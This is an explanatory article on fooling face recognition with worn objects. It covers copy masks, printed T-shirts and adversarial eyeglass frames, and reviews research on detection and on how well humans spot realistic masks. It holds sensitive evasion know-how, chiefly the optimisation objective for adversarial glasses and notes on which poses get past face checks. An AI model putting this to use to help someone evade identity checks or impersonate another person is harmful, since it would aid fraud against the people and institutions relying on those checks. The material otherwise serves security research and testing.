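# Fooling Facial Recognition with Prosthetics, Masks and Other Physical Objects

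## How face recognition works and how a worn object can mislead it

Face recognition software identifies people, or checks that they are who they claim to be, from images of their faces. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies use it to compare travellers with their passports, and police use it to search collections of photographs. Anyone who can stand in front of the camera can try to mislead the software without having access to it. Some people use a copy of another person's face, such as a photograph or a mask. Researchers have also built glasses, hats and facial pieces that change the result without resembling any particular person.

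In biometrics, the field that identifies people by bodily traits, this is called a presentation attack, meaning that somebody shows a sensor something intended to make the system decide wrongly. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, which reports a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish it from digital injection, where the attacker feeds a false image into the system behind the camera. They also distinguish two aims. In impersonation, the attacker wants the system to accept them as a particular other person, for instance to get into that person's bank account. In dodging (NIST's word is "evasion"), the attacker wants the system not to recognise them, for instance on the way into a casino.

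### From the camera to a decision

Most current systems follow the same steps, and each step discards a great deal of information. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) gives the figures below for a typical system. A surveillance frame holds about 2 million pixel values. A detector finds the face and marks five landmarks, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Alignment software then rotates, scales and crops the picture to put those landmarks in standard positions, leaving a square of 12,544 pixels. The recogniser, a neural network, converts the square into 512 numbers, called an embedding. The system compares this embedding with a stored one to get a single similarity score, and declares a match if the score is above a threshold.

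Face recognition depends on detection and alignment. *CipherFace* (2025), a design for encrypted face recognition, cites research in which detection accounted for up to 42% of a pipeline's performance and alignment for another 6%. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an older recogniser, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two-thirds of its errors.

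A worn object can disrupt face detection and alignment, before recognition begins. If it covers enough of the face, the detector may find no face, and if it displaces the landmarks, the recogniser receives a misaligned crop. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) measured this second effect in photographs digitally altered to protect privacy. The landmarks moved by only 2.56 pixels in pictures 256 pixels wide, but this added between 1.8 and 4.4 percentage points to the share of photographs that escaped recognition, depending on the method.

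Engineers usually get the 512 numbers by training a network to name the people in a large labelled collection of photographs, then taking the output of the layer just before the one that does the naming (*On Pairwise Quantile Regression*, 2026). None of the numbers stands for a simple feature such as the width of a nose. Together, they can also describe people outside the collection. *ArcFace* (Deng, 2018) added a requirement about angles to the training so that embeddings of different people point in clearly different directions. Many systems still build on ArcFace and compare faces by the angle between their embeddings.

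### The similarity score, with an example

The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

S(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides that sum by the lengths of the two lists as vectors, so that only their directions affect the score. The score is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions.

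Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. The attacker's is (1, 0), the target's is (0.2, 0.98), and the threshold is 0.40. The products add up to 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.98 = 0.2, and both lengths are almost exactly 1, so the score is 0.20 and there is no match. The attacker then puts on an object that shifts their embedding to (1, 0.3). The products add up to 1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.494, and the attacker's embedding has length 1.044. The score is now about 0.47, which is above the threshold, so the system accepts the attacker as the target.

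The score rose because of the direction of the shift. An equal shift the other way, to (1, −0.3), would have lowered the score to about −0.09. In two dimensions, a careless attacker might get the direction right by luck, but real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which makes this very unlikely. A random shift of length 0.3 in 512 dimensions typically has a component of only about 0.013 towards any particular target, so a score that began at 0.20 would end up between 0.18 and 0.20. An ordinary pair of glasses does not produce a truly random shift, but the arithmetic shows why arbitrary disguises rarely make one person match a chosen other, and why an attacker has to find the right direction to impersonate someone.

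Dodging, unlike impersonation, can move the embedding in almost any direction, provided it ends up far enough from the wearer's own stored one. The shifted embedding in the example, (1, 0.3), still scores 0.96 against (1, 0), so the system would accept the same person, wearing the same object, both as the target and as themselves. Ngan and colleagues reused their impersonation attacks to test the detection of evasion, reasoning that anyone who looks like somebody else no longer looks like themselves. That reasoning is sound for a silicone mask that covers the whole head, but it fails for small computed changes. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite earlier work in which successful impersonation did not guarantee successful dodging.

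The threshold of 0.40 is arbitrary here, but in practice engineers derive one from data by comparing many pairs of different people and picking the score that only a small share of pairs exceed. Parlayıcı and colleagues did this with 500 photographs, which form 124,750 pairs. For four recognisers common in research, the thresholds that let through 1% of the pairs were 0.179, 0.271, 0.288 and 0.467 on aligned faces. All four thresholds were higher for whole, unaligned photographs, because pictures of different people share backgrounds and framing.

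Match thresholds differ even more among working systems. The surveillance system *City Sentinel* (2026) declares a match above 0.35, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which looks for missing people in crowds, requires 0.72, though both compare 512-number ArcFace embeddings. A score of 0.47 would therefore count as a match in *City Sentinel* but fall well below the threshold in *Drishti*.

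### One stored face or thousands

In one-to-one verification, a user claims an identity and the system checks the claim. The claim can be explicit, or implied by an action such as picking up a phone, which then compares the user's face with its owner's. In one-to-many identification, the system compares a face with every face in a stored gallery, without any claim of identity, and returns the best matches.

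NIST describes two ways of running such a search. It considers a threshold appropriate for automated uses such as aircraft boarding, because false alarms must be rare and staff seldom step in. In a police investigation the threshold can be zero, so the system always returns a list of candidates for a human to examine. A person can evade the automated search by scoring below the threshold, but to evade the investigation they must rank so low on the list that the examiner never reaches them, which depends on who else is in the gallery.

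Larger galleries also contain more accidental lookalikes. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), researchers picked, for each suspect, the highest-scoring picture of somebody else from galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images. As a rough estimate, if a recogniser wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000, and if comparisons were independent (they are not quite), a search of 500 images would produce at least one false match about 5% of the time, and a search of 24,000 about 91% of the time. An object that merely scrambles the wearer's embedding is unlikely to bring it close to a chosen person's, but in a large gallery it may well end up close to someone's.

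### Copying objects and adversarial objects

The simplest way to move an embedding towards a target is to look like the target. A copying object is made to resemble a chosen person's face. Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances*, group the common ones into photographs, videos and three-dimensional masks. The attacker needs pictures of the target, which are often available on social media, but very little knowledge of the system. Success depends heavily on the sensor. For example, a depth camera can detect that a photograph is flat from depth measurements that an ordinary camera lacks.

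Designers compute an adversarial object's shape or colours to change a recogniser's output, and a human observer may see no likeness to the target. A prosthetic, a moulded or printed piece worn on the skin, can be either an imitation or an adversarial object, depending on whether its designer copied a real feature, such as a nose, or computed the shape. Many ordinary objects are neither, such as the surgical and cloth face masks in NIST's evasion test, which hide part of the face without imitating anyone.

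The calculation comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Many kinds of neural networks have this weakness, not only those that recognize faces. The mathematics that engineers use to train a network also gives its gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel became a little brighter or darker. An attacker can use the gradient to change every pixel slightly in whichever direction favors the wrong answer. Each change is tiny, but the effects of thousands of them add up.

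Larger changes to a photograph's colour values mislead recognisers much more often. Parlayıcı and colleagues used a standard gradient method to alter photographs whose colour values run from 0 to 255, then tested them on recognisers that the method had not used. When values changed by at most 8 steps, 3.2% of the altered photographs no longer matched their originals. The share rose to 59.6% with a limit of 16 steps and 96.3% with a limit of 32.

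### Why a change that works in a file may fail on a face

Those percentages belong to digital files. A person cannot alter every pixel in a camera's view, only the part that their object covers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the altered image as

x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where x is the original picture, p is the pattern, and M is a map with 1 where the object sits and 0 everywhere else. Outside the object the face stays as it was. The attacker therefore has fewer pixels to work with and usually makes up for it with much stronger changes, which people can see. (The computation for a particular object adds further terms, as with printed eyeglass frames.)

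The pattern must then still work after it has been printed, worn and photographed, a process Wang and colleagues call "virtual-to-real-to-virtual". A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. The object bends around the face and sits a little differently each time. The wearer turns their head, the light changes, and the camera samples the scene at its own resolution and adds noise. The alignment step then rotates and rescales the resulting image.

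Even the mildest of these disturbances can ruin a fine pattern. Parlayıcı and colleagues took their digitally altered photographs and, without printing or rephotographing them, shifted the grid on which the software samples them by half an output pixel. The gradient method's success fell by as much as 55.5 percentage points on one recogniser. A method that made broader, smoother changes lost at most 3.5 points under the same shift, so fragility depends on the pattern and does not protect against every attack. Researchers who design physical objects try to anticipate these losses by simulating many poses and lighting conditions while computing the pattern, but a simulation covers only the variation they thought to include.

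### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the recogniser's architecture and all its internal numbers, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access. Kilany and Mahfouz describe the usual workaround, which is to compute the change against a different recogniser and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the intended one. Transfer happens because recognisers that learn the same task from similar photographs become sensitive to some of the same changes.

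Black-box attacks vary widely in difficulty, though. Wang and colleagues use the term for attackers who can submit images to the system and observe its outputs, and some of the studies they review count how many such queries an attack needs. An attacker who can try thousands of images and see the score each time can gradually work towards a match, while someone at an airport gate gets a few tries and learns only whether the gate opened. An object that copies the target's face largely avoids the need for this feedback, since a good likeness should raise the score on any accurate recogniser.

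### The error rates

A face recognition system can fail in comparing faces, in checking for attacks, or in the two combined, and each has its own error rates. The attack check, called presentation attack detection (PAD) and also anti-spoofing or liveness detection, looks for signs that the camera is not viewing a real, unaltered face.

| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold |
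| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Share of comparisons between images of the same person that score below it |
| False accept rate (FAR) | Share of complete verifications with a false claim of identity that the system accepts |
| False reject rate (FRR) | Share of complete verifications with a true claim that the system rejects |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return a match |
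| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Share of searches for people who are in the gallery that miss them |
| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | Share of attacks that PAD passes as genuine |
| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | Share of genuine users that PAD flags as attacks |
| IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) | Share of impersonation attempts with one kind of object that the whole system accepts as the target |

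Match rates and accept rates differ because one verification may involve several attempts, and because false rejects also include cases where the camera never captures a usable image. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) writes the false match and false non-match rates as functions of the threshold T, FMR(T) and FNMR(T). Raising T lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. For one-to-many search, NIST (2021) adds the number of people in the gallery to the formula, because a larger gallery is more likely to contain a lookalike.

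Presentation attack detection (PAD) has its own threshold, which trades missed attacks against false alarms. In NIST's 2023 test, Ngan and colleagues measured both errors for one kind of impersonation attack, which NIST chose not to describe publicly. When they limited false alarms to 1% of genuine users, the best algorithm missed 13% of attacks. When they limited missed attacks to 1%, the best algorithm flagged 20% of genuine users.

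None of the match or accept rates measures security against a worn object. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules by which the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies biometric products, computes the false accept rate from "zero-effort" impostors, who simply present their own faces against someone else's record. The document warns that this rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. IAPAR measures that. At the stricter of FIDO's two levels for remote identity checks, a system may accept about 1 in 3,000 false claims from zero-effort impostors, but up to 7% of attempts with any one kind of attack object and 4% across all kinds. A system can therefore pass even if one kind of attack object succeeds about 200 times as often as zero-effort impostors do.

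Older documents, such as the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019), use the name IAPMR, with "match" in place of "accept". The 2023 revision of the international PAD standard also introduced RIAPAR, which combines accepted attacks with rejected genuine users, as Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* explains. A vendor therefore can't get a good RIAPAR score by rejecting everyone.

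### Why "attack success rate" has no fixed meaning

Most research papers on adversarial objects report an attack success rate instead of these standard rates. Wang and colleagues define it as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of adversarial examples. This formula doesn't specify what counts as a successful attack or what researchers include in the denominator.

Whether an attack counts as a success depends partly on its aim. The shifted embedding in the worked example succeeds at impersonation but fails at dodging. The threshold also matters, because one that is too low makes impersonation look easier and dodging harder. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined thirteen published methods for altering photographs and found that ten used the same four thresholds, apparently copied from paper to paper since 2021. On whole photographs, those thresholds wrongly matched 2.3% to 5.4%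 of pairs of strangers, rather than the 1% assumed in the papers. When the researchers reran two of the impersonation methods with a corrected threshold, success fell from 30.2% to 14.1% for one and from 31.6% to 14.7% for the other.

The images that go into the recogniser matter as much. In the same study, a dodging method succeeded on 54.8% of whole photographs but on 24.4% of the same files after normal detection and alignment. Two published papers tested the same method on the same dataset at the same nominal thresholds, and their results for a single recogniser differed by up to 23.7 percentage points. All of these are digital alterations, so the sizes of the gaps do not carry over to worn objects, but researchers who test worn objects make the same choices and additional ones. Some photograph the wearer in a laboratory and feed the pictures to a recogniser with no PAD, while others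 put the wearer in front of a complete device. If PAD stops 90% of the attempts with a certain mask and the recogniser matches half of the rest, the whole system accepts 5%, but a test of the recogniser alone might report 50%.

The measured success rate can also depend on whether matches are counted by frame or by person. Say ten people each wear an object in front of a camera for 100 frames, and the recogniser matches 10% of all frames to the target. One wearer may have matched in every frame and the other nine in none, or each of the ten may have matched in ten frames. A door that opens at the first match would have let in one person in the first case and all ten in the second.

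## Masks and shirts that copy a chosen person's face

Around 2013 the Chicago artist Leo Selvaggio began offering strangers his own face as a disguise. He sold a photorealistic 3D-printed mask of it, which he called a prosthetic, under the name URME ("you are me"). Selvaggio explains in *URME Surveillance* that face recognition cameras would identify anyone wearing the mask as him and attribute their actions to him. The wearer tries to dodge recognition by impersonating someone who has agreed to it.

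He also hoped to fill surveillance systems with false records. Cox (2014), in *The rise of the anti-facial recognition movement*, quotes him asking how an automated system would interpret "a hundred Leos walking in public spaces". By September 2014 he had sold seven of the masks and just over 50 of a cheap cardboard version. He later gave away more than 500 paper masks at two festivals.

Selvaggio told Valentine, in *Masks for the Surveillance State*, that he copied a real face because an invented one would have no data attached to it, so a recognition system would expose it as a fake. He also said an invented face might happen to resemble a real person who had never consented. He thought people on the street would notice a covered or painted face but not an ordinary-looking one.

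### What Facebook's recognition showed

The main evidence that the mask worked is one sentence from Selvaggio's 2014 crowdfunding page. BizPac Review (2014) quotes him as saying that he had tested all the URME devices and that each "properly identifies the wearer of me on Facebook". Security Today's *Trick Surveillance Cameras by Wearing Artist's Face Mask* (2014) attributes the same claim to him. He did not say how many wearers or photographs he used, or how often the devices failed. His later account of the project lists many exhibitions but no test results. The International Spy Museum's *URME Anti-Facial Recognition Mask* broadens the claim, saying that "any camera systems" with face recognition software will identify the wearer as Selvaggio.

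The Facebook result is believable, but it would not prove much. Facebook's software suggested names for the faces in users' photographs, mostly from their friends, so suggesting Selvaggio's name meant that the mask looked more like him than like a few hundred other people. A city's police system searches a far larger gallery, and Selvaggio may not be in it. If he is not, the mask may still hide the wearer, but the search cannot return Selvaggio's name or create a false record of him. Facebook shut down its tagging system in 2021, so nobody can repeat the test.

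### Moulded masks and the match threshold

Biometrics researchers were testing similar masks at about the same time. In 2013 Erdogmus and Marcel released 3DMAD, a dataset of 76,500 video frames of 17 people, with a rigid life-size mask and a paper mask of each. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) collects the early results. On 3DMAD, one recogniser accepted 65.7% of mask attempts as the target and another accepted 84.1%. On a separate set of masks, two more recognisers accepted 78.3% and 97.6%.

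Those figures are less alarming than they look because the researchers set every threshold at the equal error rate, the score at which a recogniser rejects genuine users at the same rate as it accepts strangers. If a weak recogniser makes each mistake 5% of the time, one stranger in twenty gets in without a mask, and even a crude likeness will improve the odds. The recognisers in these studies were also older designs, which compared hand-chosen measurements of texture instead of learned embeddings.

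In 2019, Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) published a stricter test in *Custom silicone Face Masks*. They used silicone masks of eight real people, which cost about $4,000 each. They photographed the masks and the people with three phones, then compared the pictures with one enrolled photograph of each person on two commercial recognisers, VeriLook 10.0 and FaceVACS 9.1.4. The recognisers' makers supplied thresholds for false accept rates of 0.1% and 0.01%. The table shows the share of mask attempts that each recogniser accepted as the target (the IAPAR).

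| Phone | VeriLook at 0.1% | FaceVACS at 0.1% | Either recogniser at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone X | 10.12% | 19.02% | 0% |
| Samsung S7 | 12.21% | 3.31% | 0% |
| Samsung S8 | 28.20% | 20.51% | 0% |

At the looser threshold, masks succeeded between 33 and 282 times as often as a stranger would be expected to. At the stricter threshold, no mask succeeded. Neither recogniser rejected a genuine user at either threshold.

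The distribution of scores explains this. When Ramachandra and colleagues plotted VeriLook's scores, genuine users scored well above strangers, while the masks' scores largely overlapped with the strangers'. By VeriLook's measure, most masks resembled their targets only a little more than a random person would. The 0.1% threshold fell within the upper part of the masks' scores. The 0.01% threshold was above all the masks' scores but below the genuine users', so it rejected every mask without rejecting any genuine users. Raising the threshold works only against a poor likeness, because if a copy scores as high as the real person, any threshold that rejects the copy also rejects the person.

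The zeros need some caution. Each phone produced between 181 and 247 mask scores per recogniser, all from the same eight masks. Even if those attempts had been independent, no successes in 200 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The genuine users had posed for portraits in good light. In a dim hallway, or years after enrolment, some would score lower, and a strict threshold might reject them. The researchers photographed the masks on stands with artificial eyes, and they note that tests on living wearers are still needed.

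The results for rigid and silicone masks are hard to compare because the studies used different thresholds, recognisers and masks. A 2018 study by Bhattacharjee, Mohammadi and Marcel helps a little. It tested six custom silicone masks on three neural-network recognisers from academic research and found all three vulnerable. Ramachandra and colleagues judged the commercial systems they tested to be less vulnerable than these academic ones.

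That seems to conflict with Ibsen and colleagues' report that recognisers that are better with genuine users are also easier to fool. Their evidence includes tests with printed photographs and replayed video, in which three neural networks accepted 92.7% to 99.8% of attacks, while an older method, which also rejected many genuine users, accepted only 36.1%. The results probably differ because of the quality of the copy. A good photograph preserves almost everything that a recogniser uses, so a better recogniser matches it more reliably. A moulded mask only approximates the face, so a recogniser that is better at telling similar people apart should also be better at telling the mask from the person it copies.

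Ramachandra and colleagues also tested five PAD methods on the silicone masks. The best, which uses fine patterns of light and dark in the skin, made no errors when its training and test pictures came from the same phone. When it was trained on pictures from one phone and tested on pictures from the other two, it had equal error rates of 24.7% to 40.7%, depending on the training phone.

### Photographs on nylon

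A cheaper way to copy a face is to put a photograph of the target on stretchable cloth instead of moulding a mask. For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues ordered 28 nylon masks online, 26 with men's faces and two with women's. Twenty-five people wore them over the face or on the back of the head, and the researchers also fitted them to the front and back of three mannequins. They filmed everything indoors on an iPhone 11 Pro, using the front camera for masks over the face and the rear camera for masks on the back of the head.

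The dataset holds 51,218 attack images, but these come from roughly 10,000 clips of 28 masks, because the researchers took five frames from each clip of a second or two. For comparison, they collected 3,760 genuine images of 100 people.

Manasa and colleagues call the masks a significant threat, but they did not run a recogniser on any of these pictures, so their results do not show whether it would accept the wearer of a nylon mask as the person shown on it. Stretching the cloth over somebody else's head changes the proportions of the face, and the effect on the similarity score has not been measured.

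The researchers tested whether five existing PAD methods could detect the masks. The methods had been trained on older public collections of attacks that included no nylon masks, and the researchers ran each method four times, leaving a different collection out of its training each time. With masks over human faces, the average equal error rate ranged from 1.95% for the best method, labelled CF, to 17.41% for the worst. With masks on the back of the head, it ranged from 4.43% to 28.40%. Masks on the back of the head were harder to detect for three of the five methods and easier for the other two.

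CF's results varied widely between runs. For masks on the front of a mannequin, the researchers set CF to miss no more than 5% of attacks, and it flagged 29.5% of genuine users on average, with a standard deviation of 40.7 percentage points. A spread that wide over four runs suggests that CF worked tolerably in three and failed almost completely in the fourth. A bank that bought such a detector would have little way of knowing beforehand whether its version worked. The genuine volunteers were also all Asian, while the masks showed Caucasian, Asian and African faces, so the detectors may have been responding partly to something other than nylon.

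### A face on a T-shirt

Facial recognition software may process a face printed on a shirt instead of the wearer's own. In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) point out that border authorities had already listed such shirts as a possible means of attack. Their study reuses a dataset from the 2022 work on T-shirts, in which eight people wore 100 shirts in front of a depth camera. At least two people wore each shirt, in eight poses, which gave 1,608 attack images. A neural network generated the faces on the shirts, so they do not belong to real people.

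For the attack to work, a face detector must first find the face on the shirt. Three common detectors did so in at least 98% of images in every pose. They usually found the wearer's real face too, which is a problem for an attacker. Even when the wearer had a surgical-style mask on, they found the real face in 92% to 100% of images. That rate dropped only when wearers hid their faces behind their hands, to between 0.5% and 11.9%.

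The 2022 team then cropped out the shirt faces and tested them on two recognisers, ArcFace and an unnamed commercial system, with thresholds set for a false match rate of 0.1%. When the stored reference was the same picture as on the shirt, as it might be if a thief had the victim's passport, ArcFace accepted 98.9% of attempts and the commercial system 99.6%. When the reference was a different picture of the same invented person, the rates were 92.7% and 96.7%.

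Those last two figures may overstate how well the shirts work. The researchers made the "different" pictures by editing the original to change its age, pose, smile or lighting, and the edited pictures may resemble the original more closely than two real photographs taken years apart resemble each other. Still, at nominally the same error rate for strangers, a picture on a shirt did several times better than a $4,000 silicone mask, presumably because it was a picture. The two tests used different recognisers and reference photographs, so the exact ratio means little.

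A face recognition model may also accept a cropped face when the full system would reject the person standing at the gate. For example, a system might use RetinaFace, one of the three detectors, and refuse any image with two faces in it. When wearers hid behind their hands, RetinaFace missed the real face in about 88% of images. If those misses are independent of ArcFace's 92.7% acceptance rate, about 82% of attempts would get through. RetinaFace found the real face every time in the other poses, so this system would have accepted none of those attempts. Any staff watching an airport gate would also probably notice a traveller who approached with both hands over their face.

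Ordinary PAD methods performed poorly. The 2022 team tried five on the cropped faces, and the best, a combination of two, had an equal error rate of 12.5%. The two trained on other kinds of attack had rates of around 25%. Adding depth measurements did not help one of those, possibly because the training data came from a different depth set-up. A face on a shirt isn't reliably flat in any case, since the cloth follows the body.

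The 2026 study takes a simpler approach, using the whole picture to check whether the face is where a head should be. One program draws a box around the person and another draws a box around each face. The check measures how far the top of the lowest face box is below the top of the person box. This gap is small for a real face, because the head is at the top of the body, and large for a face on the chest. The check uses the lowest face, so it catches the shirt whether or not the software also finds the wearer's real face.

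On the 1,608 attacks and 152 genuine images of 19 people, a cut-off between about 0.3 and 0.4 on the researchers' scale separated the two groups perfectly. Every picture was taken against a plain white wall, with the subject visible from head to waist. The method also assumes that only one person is in view. That is reasonable inside a one-person border gate but much less so in a station concourse, where a child standing in front of a parent could trigger it. The method cannot catch somebody who holds the printed face in front of their own, because the printed face is then in the right place. Ibsen and colleagues suggest running ordinary PAD on images that pass the position check.

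### Whether people notice a realistic mask

Selvaggio admitted that anyone who inspected the URME mask closely would spot it, but he relied on people in a crowd not looking closely. Many organisations rely on a guard or an officer to catch what the software misses. Psychologists have tested how well people spot masks, mostly using "hyper-realistic" silicone ones that cover the whole head and neck.

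People who do not expect a mask rarely report one. Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2017), in *Hyper-realistic face masks*, asked 120 students in Britain and Japan to rate 20 photographs of faces for qualities such as trustworthiness, without telling them that one showed a mask. Nobody mentioned it, even when asked whether anything had seemed unusual. The researchers then asked passers-by outdoors about a man sitting on a bench. Of 160 people who saw him in a realistic mask, from 5 or 20 metres away, two mentioned a mask unprompted and three more after a prompt. All five had been 5 metres away.

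Passers-by who didn't mention a mask were not necessarily deceived. Even when the man wore an obvious party mask for comparison, only about half used the word "mask" when asked what they thought of him. The researchers' last question, whether he was wearing a mask, gives a fairer measure. The share who said yes was 96.5% for the party masks, 42.5% for the realistic masks, and 8.6% for his bare face. So some viewers had noticed something odd about the realistic masks, but more than half still took the mask for a face even when asked directly.

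People spot masks better when they know to look for them. In *More human than human*, Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2019) showed people pairs of photographs, one of a real face and one of a mask, and asked which was the mask. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The error rate was 33% for the 120 people who saw each pair for half a second, and 20% for another 120 who had unlimited time.

How well viewers spotted realistic masks in single photographs depended heavily on what they thought a mask looked like. In *Individual differences in hyper-realistic mask detection* (Sanders and Jenkins, 2018), 30 students sorted real faces from a mixture of party masks and realistic ones. They caught 40% of the realistic masks, with individual scores ranging from 5% to 100%. Another 30 students, who did the task without the party masks, caught 74%. A guard who expects masks to look like party masks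 may also miss many realistic ones.

The second group also mistook about 9% of the real faces for masks. That error rate would matter much more at a border than in the experiment, where half the pictures showed masks. If one traveller in 10,000 wore a mask, officers who performed like those students would stop roughly 880 people with ordinary faces and have a 74% chance of catching the mask wearer.

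*Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest experiment to a real identity check. At the Science Museum in London, 54 visitors acted as passport officers. Each compared a passport photograph with a "traveller" in a silicone mask, who sat two metres away and stayed in view throughout. When asked whether there was any reason to refuse him entry, 13% mentioned a mask. Including those who noticed a disguise only after the questionnaire suggested it, the total was 12 of the 54 (22%). The researchers then explained that the man was sometimes a fraudster in a realistic mask and asked whether he was wearing one now. Ninety per cent said yes, and 10% looked at him again and said no.

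The 90% figure probably overstates how well people could detect the mask. The traveller wore it all evening, so the test didn't show how many visitors, after reading about mask fraud, would have said that a bare-faced person was wearing a mask.

The visitors were better at rejecting the match. Half of them had a passport with a photograph of another man who looked rather like the mask, and only 8% (about two people) accepted it. However, the researchers had picked that photograph from an existing collection, whereas a fraudster could order a mask to fit a stolen passport. When the passport showed the man in the mask, 82% accepted it, so anyone who got a document issued with a masked photograph would face an easier check.

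None of these viewers were trained officers, and it is uncertain whether officers would do better. Robertson and colleagues cite earlier research that found no clear advantage from professional experience in matching faces, and a passenger wearing a silicone mask once passed the identity checks at Hong Kong airport. Choosing staff who are good at matching faces may not help either. The visitors had all taken a standard face-matching test beforehand, and those who noticed the mask early averaged 83%, against 81% for the rest. Training might help more. Sanders and Jenkins found that masks and real faces differed most just below the eyes, and that the most accurate viewers' answers followed the differences there, while the least accurate viewers' answers did not.

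## Printed eyeglass frames

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) described eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition software without looking like another person, unlike a mask or a printed shirt. The four researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, covered ordinary thick-rimmed frames with a computed pattern of colours. Three of them wore the frames in front of a camera, and the software often took them for other people, including film actors.

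The researchers who designed the frames wanted an object that worked in front of a real camera and that bystanders would not notice. Heavy makeup and light-emitting glasses could already defeat some software, but anyone nearby would see them. Someone wearing patterned glasses can also plausibly blame the software if it fails to recognise them.

### Why the pattern sits on glasses

The researchers began with digital photographs. When they could alter any pixel of the face, both dodging and impersonation succeeded every time against a recogniser trained to identify 2,622 celebrities. The average change was only 1.7 colour steps, which is probably too small for a person to see but also too small to print accurately. When the researchers printed a pattern and scanned it back in, the colours were off by 22.9 steps on average, about 13 times the average change made to the photographs.

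Glasses gave the researchers a small surface on which large changes would look acceptable. The frames covered about 6.5% of the pixels in an aligned picture of a face. By digitally changing only that area, the researchers dodged all three of their recognisers in every attempt. Impersonation succeeded in 91.67% of attempts on the 2,622-person recogniser and in all attempts on the two smaller ones.

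### The objective, term by term

To find a pattern that would survive printing and wearing, the researchers had a computer minimise a sum of three terms:

Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

Here r is the pattern, x is a photograph of the wearer, t is the target, and the sum Σ runs over a set of photographs. The plus sign is shorthand for replacing the pixels where the frames sit with the pattern. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the second and third terms. The computer starts with frames of a single colour and adjusts them step by step along the gradient.

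The classification loss measures how far the recogniser is from naming the target:

loss(x, t) = −log( exp(f_t) / (exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + … + exp(f_N)) )

N is the number of people the recogniser knows, and f_t is its output for the target. The fraction is the target's share of the total. The loss is 4.6 when this share is 0.01 and about 0.1 when it is 0.9, so lowering the loss pushes the recogniser towards the target's name. For dodging, the researchers replaced t with the wearer's own identity and reversed the sign of the loss, which pushes the recogniser away from the right answer.

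A pattern tuned to a single photograph can depend on details of that photograph, such as the exact tilt of the head, and fail when the wearer moves. The researchers therefore added up the loss over 30 to 50 photographs with slight changes of pose, so a pattern could score well only if it worked on most of them. They also shifted and rotated the frames a little at every step, because real glasses slip.

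The second term, total variation, deals with the camera:

TV(r) = Σ √( (r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})² )

Total variation measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours below and to the right. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a patch of even colour scores zero, and each pixel of a black-and-white checkerboard adds about 1.41. A camera blurs a fine checkerboard into grey, which would erase any effect that depended on it. Keeping total variation low forces the pattern into broad, smooth patches that a camera can record and that the researchers thought would also look more natural.

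The third term, the non-printability score, deals with the printer's limited range of colours. For a pixel of colour q, the score is the product of its distances from every colour p in a set P of printable colours:

NPS(q) = ∏ |q − p|

If q matches any printable colour, one of the distances is zero, so the product is zero. The pattern's score is the sum of these products over all its pixels. Printers also shift the colours they can reproduce, and the researchers corrected for that separately.

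### Three wearers in one room

Three of the researchers tested the printed frames on themselves. They used two recognisers, which they had built by retraining the end of the celebrity network. One could identify ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities, and the other could identify 143, of whom 140 were celebrities. Both were trained to recognise the three wearers and identified them correctly in every photograph without the frames.

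The researchers took all the photographs in a room without outside windows. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 images. The researchers chose the impersonation targets at random. The table gives the share of images in which each attempt succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the recogniser's confidence passed a threshold.

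| Wearer | People known | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man, 41 | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| South Asian woman, 24 | 10 | 97.22% | Male colleague, 24 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Middle Eastern man, 24 | 10 | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| White man, 41 | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| South Asian woman, 24 | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
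| Middle Eastern man, 24 | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

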